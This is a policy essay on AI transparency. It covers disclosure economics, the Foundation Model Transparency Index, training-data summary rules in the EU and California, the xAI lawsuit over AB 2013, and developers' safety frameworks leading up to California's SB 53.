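In an independent study, *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied the same 24 pre-training indicators to 41 releases from 17 families of models with downloadable weights. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in a family, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Llama's score fell from 10 points to 6 and then rose to 8, while DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

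This supports the claim of a decline only moderately. Excluding ties, the split is 11 to six, and 17 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Older releases have also had longer to accumulate documentation, and the sample excludes closed-weight models such as OpenAI's o3.

Several leading companies disclose less about their newer models than they did about earlier ones, and far fewer are willing to fill in the questionnaire, but the evidence does not show that the whole industry became 17 points less transparent.

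### Why companies stay silent

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions firms will disclose information even if no law requires it.

Suppose that the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stays silent, buyers assume a quality of 50, so every firm above 50 gains by disclosing. Buyers then infer that the remaining silent firms lie between 0 and 50 and value their products at 25, which gives every firm above 25 a reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst firms have nothing to gain by disclosing.

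Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia soon added a cost of disclosure, which stops the process partway. Let the cost be 15, and let *t* be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The silent firms lie between 0 and *t*, so buyers value them at the average, *t*/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off receives *t* − 15 if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't:

*t* − 15 = *t*/2, so *t* = 30

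A firm with a quality of 40 discloses because it keeps 25 after the cost of disclosing and would receive only 15 by staying silent. A firm with a quality of 20 would keep 5, so it stays silent and receives 15. 30% of firms disclose nothing. The cut-off is always twice the cost, and no firm discloses once the cost reaches 50.

Foundation model developers do report that disclosure has drawbacks. Google told the index team that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its approach. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about proprietary information. Naming data sources can also attract lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The drawbacks are probably greatest for the companies with the most advanced models. IBM, with its $10 million model, has less of a technical lead to give away.

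Unravelling also depends on buyers noticing when a firm withholds information and judging it less favourably as a result. Businesses that build on a model have more reason to do this than people who use a chatbot at home. In 2025 the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. This fits the theory, but four companies is a very small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

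Another economist, Ronald Dye, pointed out in 1985 that silence hurts a firm less when buyers can't tell whether it has the information. This is a problem with foundation models, because buyers can't distinguish a company that never measured its train-test overlap from one that measured it and disliked the result.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because large companies like these want to avoid a particularly low score but gain little from a very high one.

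The simple model with costs can't produce this pattern, because its firms disclose everything or nothing. But a real company can decide on each indicator separately. It will start with the indicators that are least costly to disclose and stop when the next disclosure would cost more than the extra point is worth. If most of the benefit comes from avoiding the lowest scores, it may well stop at around 40. The individual results fit this fairly well. Every company publishes its terms of use, which can help it in court, but only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

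The suggestion remains a conjecture, and some companies don't fit it. Meta wrote its own report and still lost almost half its points. xAI scored 14, so the risk of embarrassment was evidently not enough to make it prevent a low score.

If the conjecture is right, publicity can get firms to make cheap disclosures, but expensive ones would require a law. The economic model does not by itself justify such a law. In that model, disclosure costs 15 and only moves buyers' money from worse firms to better ones, so forcing every firm to disclose would be wasteful. An argument for mandatory disclosure has to rely on benefits the economic model leaves out, such as safer products, or information for people harmed by a foundation model they never bought.

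### The proposal for transparency reports

After the first edition, the team proposed in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) that developers publish periodic reports covering the 100 indicators. They took the idea from social media and telecommunications companies, which publish figures on government requests for data and on the posts they remove. Google published such a report in 2010, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had done the same. Far fewer have started since then, and X has stopped updating its transparency page.

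Bommasani and colleagues drew six principles from this history. The better social media reports already follow three of them by keeping the information in one place, arranging it under predictable headings, and giving readers enough context to interpret it. Reports usually don't follow the other three, which are that someone other than the company should decide what goes into the report, all companies should use the same format, and each should explain how it calculated its figures. Without that explanation, a reader might mistake the number of rule violations a developer detected for the number that occurred. The developer could estimate how many occurred by checking a random sample of use.

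A company that refuses to answer a question should keep the empty field in its report and, where it can, say why.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, provides an example of what a company may reveal when it no longer chooses what to report. In its first report under that law, X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English, but no more than two each for Dutch, Polish, Hebrew and several other languages.

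Bommasani and colleagues hoped that a single report could satisfy several governments and so reduce the cost of compliance. To assess how realistic this was, they compared the index's original 100 indicators with six government policies as they stood in February 2024.

| Policy | Type | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Bill | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
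| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct | Voluntary | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order on AI | Binding | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The six policies together covered 43 of the indicators, which leaves 57 that no government had asked for. Five of the six wanted companies to describe their models' limitations and the measures they take against risks. None asked about the people who label training data. (The paper's text gives the average overlap as ten indicators, but the counts in the table average nearly 14.)

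The figure of 30 for the AI Act overstates how much public transparency the Act requires, because the count includes information that goes only to regulators or downstream developers. The executive order required disclosure only to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer, introduced the American bill in December 2023, two months after the first edition of the index. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to write disclosure rules for foundation models. The rules would have covered any model with more than 30,000 users or 100,000 outputs a month. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

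On 26 March 2026, Beyer introduced a new version in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, with the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Sara Jacobs. It would raise the threshold to 10 million monthly users or downloads. It would also cover companies that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or whose model performed very well at tasks that could endanger security, public health or civil rights. The new bill would therefore exclude most small developers whom the first would have covered.

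The FTC would have a year to write the rules. Companies would have to publish:

- a "sufficiently detailed summary" of where their training data came from, with a broad description of its size and composition
- the model's intended purposes and foreseen limitations
- test results, including how the model handles questions about health, weapons and elections
- information on the computing power used to train and run the model

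The bill resembles the proposal for transparency reports in several respects. The FTC would decide what companies must disclose, and it would collect the disclosures on one website in a machine-readable format. A company could comply with a model card that contained the required information. It could also redact passages to protect security or to comply with federal law, as long as it identified and briefly justified each redaction. Commercial secrecy is not a permitted reason. "Fully open-source" models would be exempt, although the bill doesn't define the term.

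*Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists among the bill's supporters the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members want to know whose work went into training. Companies have a different reason to want a federal rule, because they have asked for one national standard in place of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors had talked many times with model developers and wanted to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" approach and "the Wild West".

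The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8094 (119th) Legislative Design*. It will lapse, as the first one did, unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

### Did lawmakers take their rules from the index?

When the index first appeared, Bommasani hoped it would guide policymakers in the EU, the United States and elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The legislative record gives only limited support to Wan and colleagues' claim that the AI Act and the first American bill incorporated the index.

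The dates count against a strong version of this claim for the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, four months before the index existed. That text already required developers of foundation models to draw up technical documentation and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the final Act in December 2023, so they could have used the index when they settled the details, but Wan and colleagues offer no evidence that they did. The 30 shared requirements don't prove it either, since the index and the Act could both have drawn on older ideas such as datasheets and model cards.

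The law certainly had some influence on the index. In June 2023 Bommasani, Klyman and two Stanford colleagues graded ten developers against the Parliament's draft. For the 2025 edition, the team matched its data indicators to the EU's template for training summaries. Wan and colleagues expect the legal duty to publish these summaries to raise scores in future editions. If it does, the higher scores will be evidence of the law's effect.

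The claim is more plausible for the American bill, which came two months after the index and shared ten of its upstream indicators, more than any other policy. This evidence is also circumstantial, and the bill's 2026 text does not mention the index.

Interviews with the AI Act's negotiators could show more conclusively whether any of them had used the Stanford index. Bommasani and colleagues, in their account of the 2024 edition, describe a similar study of an older index, which ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The study's author read the organisers' internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups before concluding that the index had influenced them. Until someone interviews the negotiators, Bommasani's later work on the Code of Practice is a much better documented link to European rules.

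There is firmer evidence that the index changed what companies publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned roughly half their points from information they first disclosed through the index process.

### What a point is worth

The scorers decide whether a company's answer meets an indicator's definition, but they can't inspect the company's records to check whether the answer is true. Social media companies' transparency reports drew the same objection, because outsiders seldom had enough access to check the figures. Critics called those reports "ethics-washing", a way to look responsible without changing anything.

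A true answer may still be of little use. A company that rents its computing power can earn the point for energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. Readers then know whom to ask, but not how much energy the training took. Wan and colleagues also report that almost every IBM answer follows the format of the sample answers that the team supplied. IBM may have done this because it took the exercise seriously or because it had learned how to pass the test.

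Total scores can also hide changes. Islam and Zaman gave two successive versions of OLMo, a fully open model, the same 17 points, although the newer version gained three disclosures and lost three others. They caution that such scores do not directly measure whether documentation is useful or development is responsible. Low scores do not prove bad conduct either. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on what they disclose about changes to models after release, warns that missing disclosure is not evidence of misconduct or an intent to deceive. The AI Safety Index, a separate scorecard, grades companies' safety practices more directly.

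Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this criticism. In their proposal for transparency reports, they call transparency a means to other goals and say its value depends on a scheme's design. Some of the 2025 indicators are harder to satisfy with empty words. To earn the points for reproducible evaluations, a company must publish the code and prompts so that outsiders can rerun the test. Only IBM did so for its risk tests.

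A defender of the index could add that a public claim is easier to disprove than silence. A former employee can contradict it, a rival can compare it with other figures, and a regulator may be able to punish a company for misleading its customers. This is a good argument for making companies answer, though it gives no reason to trust an answer before someone has checked it.

A company's transparency score depends as much on which questions are chosen as on how strict they are. *MÖVE* scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the AI Act's documentation rules, and the average was 64% of the available points. Two small Llama models from Meta tied for third, with 31 points out of 42. Meta does fairly well on that test but poorly on the Stanford index, partly because the two cover different models and partly because the Stanford index includes questions on many topics the Act leaves out, such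 as the cost of building a model and the pay of data workers.

The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM received the highest score in the index's history. The team discloses these partnerships and says they did not affect the scoring. It has also published the companies' reports, so readers can examine each answer behind IBM's 95 points.

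## Summaries of training data

When companies can choose what to publish, they publish little about training data. In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that the 13 companies earned on average 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and languages. The 12 companies other than IBM earned a combined five of 60 possible points on the five questions about data properties.

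The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. Both leave much room for argument about how much a summary must contain.

### Who wants to know

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to find out whether xAI's model Grok was trained on one of her drawings. EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for data, unless the owner has reserved that right. Many owners reserve it in a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should leave alone. To check whether a developer respected her wishes, the illustrator needs to know which crawler visited her site and when.

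Privacy advocates want to know whether a developer trained on personal information, including what people typed into its own chatbot. Researchers look for the causes of a model's biases in its training data, or want to know whether the data included questions from a test the model did well on. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, includes people and companies choosing between AI products among those with an interest in the data.

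No single summary of training data can serve every reader. A list of websites would help an illustrator, and a breakdown by language would help someone studying bias, but measuring train-test overlap requires the training text itself.

### The blueprint and the audits

The AI Act doesn't say how detailed a "sufficiently detailed" summary has to be, so that depended on the AI Office's template. The European think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, drafted their own template to try to influence the AI Office's.

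Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *“Sufficiently detailed”?*, began with the Act's statement that the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests" to enforce their rights. They worked out which rights and interests justify access to information about training data, and designed a form to serve them. Copyright holders are the obvious example, and the think tank's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) also names privacy watchdogs. The form had to respect trade secrets and the privacy of people who appear in the data. After comments and a workshop with experts from industry, universities and civil society, the two organisations published a second version, Open Future's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024), which starts with the total size of the training data.

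Shayne Longpre leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace where AI datasets come from. They examine public datasets that developers are known to use, without asking companies for anything.

In their first large audit, published in 2023, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the licences that were stated were wrong. A developer could therefore name every dataset it used and still not know whether it had permission to use them all.

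*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit, covered 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in three widely used collections of web text. Within about a year, website owners had closed off 5% of all the text in one of these collections, C4, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Dates therefore matter in a training summary. A newspaper that forbids crawling today may have allowed it in 2022, so if a developer names the newspaper without saying when it collected the text, readers cannot tell whether the developer ignored a prohibition.

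The Initiative can't inspect the pages that OpenAI or Google collected with their own crawlers. For those, outsiders depend on what the companies disclose.

### The European template

The Commission published the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries took effect. The notice describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Providers of models that were already on the market when the duty took effect have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

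The template is a six-page form in three sections. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, ticks the kinds of data it used, such as text or images, and gives a size for each. It also states the latest date of collection and describes the languages in the data.

The second section covers sources, under six headings:

- publicly available datasets
- private datasets, whether licensed from rights holders or obtained from others
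- data crawled from websites
- data from the developer's own users
- synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generated
- anything else

In the third section the developer explains how it respected rights reservations like the illustrator's and how it removed illegal content.

The most contested field, in the part on crawling, requires developers to list the websites from which they took the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The list must cover the top 10% of all domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small companies may instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule almost as soon as the rule appeared.

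A company that crawled 5 million domains would list 500,000 of them. The list would include Reddit or a national newspaper. It would almost certainly omit the illustrator's own site, which has only a few dozen pages, but it might include the platforms where she also posts her work.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks for less detail about data that is harder for rivals to get. Developers must name large public datasets. For content licensed from rights holders, they need only say whether such deals exist and which kinds of data they cover, without naming the publishers. They must name other private datasets only if these are already publicly known. They report sizes in very broad ranges, and the middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Act's recitals support this approach by calling for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically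 detailed".

In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Open Future took credit for some of what the Commission had adopted but warned that the template might not deliver the promised accountability.

### California's twelve items

The duties in AB 2013 began on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites, covering:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
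2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
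9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law provides no form and sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer might write a page on item 1 or only a sentence. In other respects it is broader than the European rule. It applies to finished products as well as models, to releases going back to 2022, and to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. Popular AI points out that it does not exempt small companies or open models, though it does exempt some security, aviation and defence systems.

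| | Blueprint | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Open Future and Mozilla, 2024 | European Commission, July 2025 | California legislature, 2024 |
| Legal force | None | Compulsory; the AI Office can seek fines | Compulsory; the state can probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law |
| What it covers | General-purpose models | General-purpose models on the EU market | Generative AI available to Californians |
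| Main readers | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Anyone with a legitimate interest, including rights holders | The public, as users of AI products |
| Format | A proposed form | A six-page form | None |
| Size of the data | Total size | One of three ranges for each kind of data | Number of data points, or a range |
| Crawling | Part of the information on sources | Top 10% of domains, crawler names and dates | Sources and dates, in no set detail |
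| Trade secrets | Weighed against readers' interests | Less detail on licensed and private data | No exemption |

### What companies published

For a year, hardly any of the large developers complied with the European rule. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models in the EU in the second half of 2025 with, at most, a short description of the training data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for all available summaries in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss makers of Apertus, a Polish open-source project called SpeakLeash, and Bria AI, which makes image models. They also graded a similar document that Microsoft hadn't labelled as a summary under the Act.

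A lack of time or money is a weak explanation for why the large companies had not published summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article on Tech Policy Press, argued in March that if small teams could fill in six pages, well-funded laboratories could too. The large companies published summaries shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, for example, dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. The count in its *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 by early December.

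OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a fair example of what the leading companies file.

| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Size of text data | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Licensed content | "Other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| Other private datasets | None named |
| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Period of collection | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
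| Most relevant domains | Categories of website |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Models used for synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models |

In the field for domain names, OpenAI listed types of sites and named no domains. The list includes "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories, legal and government resources", document-hosting services, community sites and regional portals. OpenAI could argue that this is sufficient because the field's heading asks for a "summary" of the most relevant domains, but a reader can't tell from the answer whether OpenAI crawled any particular site.

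The dates are also puzzling. OpenAI didn't exist until December 2015, so its crawler can't have been collecting pages in March 2013. The company may be counting pages someone else gathered earlier. In California, it states that it began collecting data around 2018. The two dates may refer to different things, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy in either document.

OpenAI is most specific about matters under its own control, such as its crawler's name and the models that generated its synthetic data. Knowing the crawler's name lets the illustrator block GPTBot, but she still can't find out what it collected before she blocked it.

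Microsoft's document for Phi-4, a small open model, is worse. When asked whether it had used public data, the company wrote that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues call this answer neither relevant nor clear. However, Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it isn't required to publish a summary until 2027.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found similar gaps in almost all of the 39 summaries. None identified the websites the developer had crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated releases they used, so nobody can look up the pages. Some of the wording commits the developer to very little. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a given date, and Microsoft that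 it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, but Anthropic's summary doesn't help readers judge whether it did.

Summaries can also be hard to find. OpenAI links to its own from a general help page on the AI Act rather than from the pages about each model.

### How far to trust the grades

The Lab gives each summary two grades, one for transparency (how clear, complete and accurate it is) and one for usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). The graders start from 242 checks and give more weight to the important fields. By December they had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had received no grade above C+ on either measure. The best grades went to small or publicly funded developers, such as the French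 company Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus.

A low grade does not prove that a company broke the law, because the graders count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who go beyond the minimum. Gahntz, who works for Mozilla and helped devise the grading, had already argued for a stricter form than the one the Commission chose when he helped write the blueprint.

High grades also need careful interpretation. Bria AI earned a B+ and an A for Bria 3.2 partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little disclosure about such data. Readers of the summary learn that the data was licensed, but the template does not require Bria to name the licensors.

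Still, the detailed results for individual summaries are convincing. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), which covers a version of the summary that OpenAI published in June, gave the company 93% for transparency about synthetic and other data. It gave the summary's section on public datasets 8% for usefulness, mainly because that section named only Common Crawl.

The law has clearly improved on voluntary disclosure in one way, by reaching companies that had volunteered almost nothing. xAI and Midjourney, which came last in the 2025 index, have now filed summaries, as have DeepSeek and ByteDance.

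It has been less successful with IBM and Writer, which took the top two places in that index. The Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's Palmyra models among 46 models that need a summary and don't seem to have one. The list is preliminary, and the Lab may have missed some documents. If the list is right, IBM, the most open company in the index, hasn't filled in a much shorter form that the law requires. It may have thought it had already disclosed enough elsewhere.

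Better answers might not satisfy critics such as Orr, who argues that a list of contents hides the practices and reasoning behind a dataset, including why a developer kept some pages and discarded others. The 2018 datasheet included questions about those choices, but the European template covers them only briefly. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the new rules to nutrition labels and think that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which labels work. Their co-authors include Bommasani and Klyman of the transparency index, who have spent years asking for disclosure.

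### Lawsuits as a reason for silence

Naming a dataset can expose a developer to lawsuits. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that turned out to be pirated. Several authors sued Meta that July and used the paper as evidence. Meta won the main copyright claim in June 2025, but by then it had stopped naming its datasets. Its paper on Llama 2, published within weeks of the lawsuit, mentions only publicly available sources. The timing is too close to prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but the case gave other companies a reason not to name their datasets.

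In a case against Anthropic, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The ruling made sources even more sensitive, because a developer's liability may now depend on where it obtained its copies, and a detailed summary would reveal that.

Rights holders can answer that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding an infringement. I think this is right, but Meta's case shows that disclosure is expensive even for a developer that mostly wins in court. The legal risk probably also helps explain who gets good grades, because a company that trains on licensed or public-domain material can fill in the form without inviting a lawsuit.

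California's AB 412, a proposed bill, would go further than AB 2013 by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often doesn't exist. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a paragraph or takes a photograph, and no register covers most of what is online. This objection is strong against requiring a list of works but weak against requiring a list of websites, because a crawler has to know the address of every page it fetches.

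### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public.

xAI challenges the California law on three grounds. First, it objects to having to describe how it builds Grok, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Second, xAI argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation. It says even a partial account of its sources could show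 rivals what data to collect. Third, it argues that the law is too vague to follow.

California replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures, like many others that sellers must make, and that courts judge rules requiring such disclosures more leniently. The summaries help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. The state also points out that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

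Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The state's justice department celebrated the ruling as a "key win" (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

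xAI can cite a September 2024 ruling in which the same appeals court sided with X, Elon Musk's social media platform, against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. But that law required companies to take positions on controversial subjects. The number of data points in a dataset is a plainer fact, so the precedent probably helps xAI less than it first appears to.

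Although it is a free-speech organisation, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also filed a brief in favour of California's law. The brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed another brief for the state, joined by a coalition of 28 scholars and civil-society groups.

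California's best defence of AB 2013 against xAI's trade-secret claim is that the law requires only high-level descriptions of training data. xAI has already posted one, which names broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties. If that is enough, the law places little burden on xAI, but an illustrator learns very little from the description. If the state can insist on more detail, xAI's arguments about secrecy and vagueness become stronger.

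At the appeal hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeals court rules, and developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

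## Company safety frameworks and the American state laws

A safety framework sets out what a developer will do if its model turns out to be dangerous. A non-profit proposed such frameworks in 2023, and within about two years California had made them compulsory for the largest developers. Legislators kept most of the proposal but left out its most demanding part, a duty to stop if the model proves too dangerous.

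### Responsible scaling

In September 2023 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and then went by the name ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Scaling means training larger models with more computing power. In its policy, a developer would state how dangerous a model it could handle with its current precautions, and when it would stop training or releasing models until those precautions improved. METR wanted each policy to cover:

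- the signs of dangerous ability that would make it unsafe to continue
- the protections needed to contain the danger
- the tests that would catch the signs early
- the developer's response, including a pause, if a model passed the limits before the protections were ready
- how outsiders could check that the developer was keeping its promises, and how it would avoid rushed or secret changes to the policy

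METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on advanced AI and people who thought worries about it were premature. Without first agreeing on the danger, both groups could support a company's promising in advance to stop if dangerous abilities appeared. The promise would restrict the company little if they never did.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, with advice from METR, a week before METR's own proposal. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

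### Thresholds, tests, safeguards and pauses

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's ordinary precautions are no longer enough. Anthropic has one for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI has thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level.

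The company tests its models to find out how close they are to a threshold. Anthropic's first policy required new tests whenever effective computing power, which also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. Anthropic designed the tests to warn well before a model reached the dangerous level, because a model might otherwise pass that level during training between rounds of tests.

A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, and others limit what users can do with the model, for example by blocking answers about weapons.

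The conditions for pausing apply when safeguards aren't ready in time. Anthropic originally promised to pause training in that case. OpenAI's first framework allowed a model's release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and further development only if it was "high" or lower.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold in its safety framework. It therefore added filters to block questions about such weapons and tightened controls on copying the weights. Because it had prepared these measures in advance, it released the model without a pause.

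### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would set thresholds for risks they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

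The signatories included Mistral, the French developer, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard published in July, still recommends that both publish a full safety framework. Neither the British nor the Korean government could punish a company that missed the deadline.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener had already introduced a bill that went further. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after several amendments that the bill's benefits probably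 outweighed its costs.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost. A smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, he argued, yet escape the rules while the public felt falsely secure.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by the experts he then convened, describes a different approach, which supporters summarise as "trust but verify". The report argues that companies know most about their own models, so the state should let them design their precautions, but that officials, outsiders and employees need ways to check their claims. Its historical examples include the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about its products' harms.

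Wiener took up this approach in July 2025 by amending another of his bills, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the amended version as requiring detailed safety protocols from large developers. A California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors.

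In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has only a narrow safe harbour, which covers incident reporting. Signing the Code therefore does not by itself satisfy California, though a company can reuse the framework it wrote for Europe.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal one.

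### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 500 billion parameters reaches that figure after training on about 33 trillion tokens. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

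Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too, because a small, specialised model still falls outside the rules however dangerous it is. However, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

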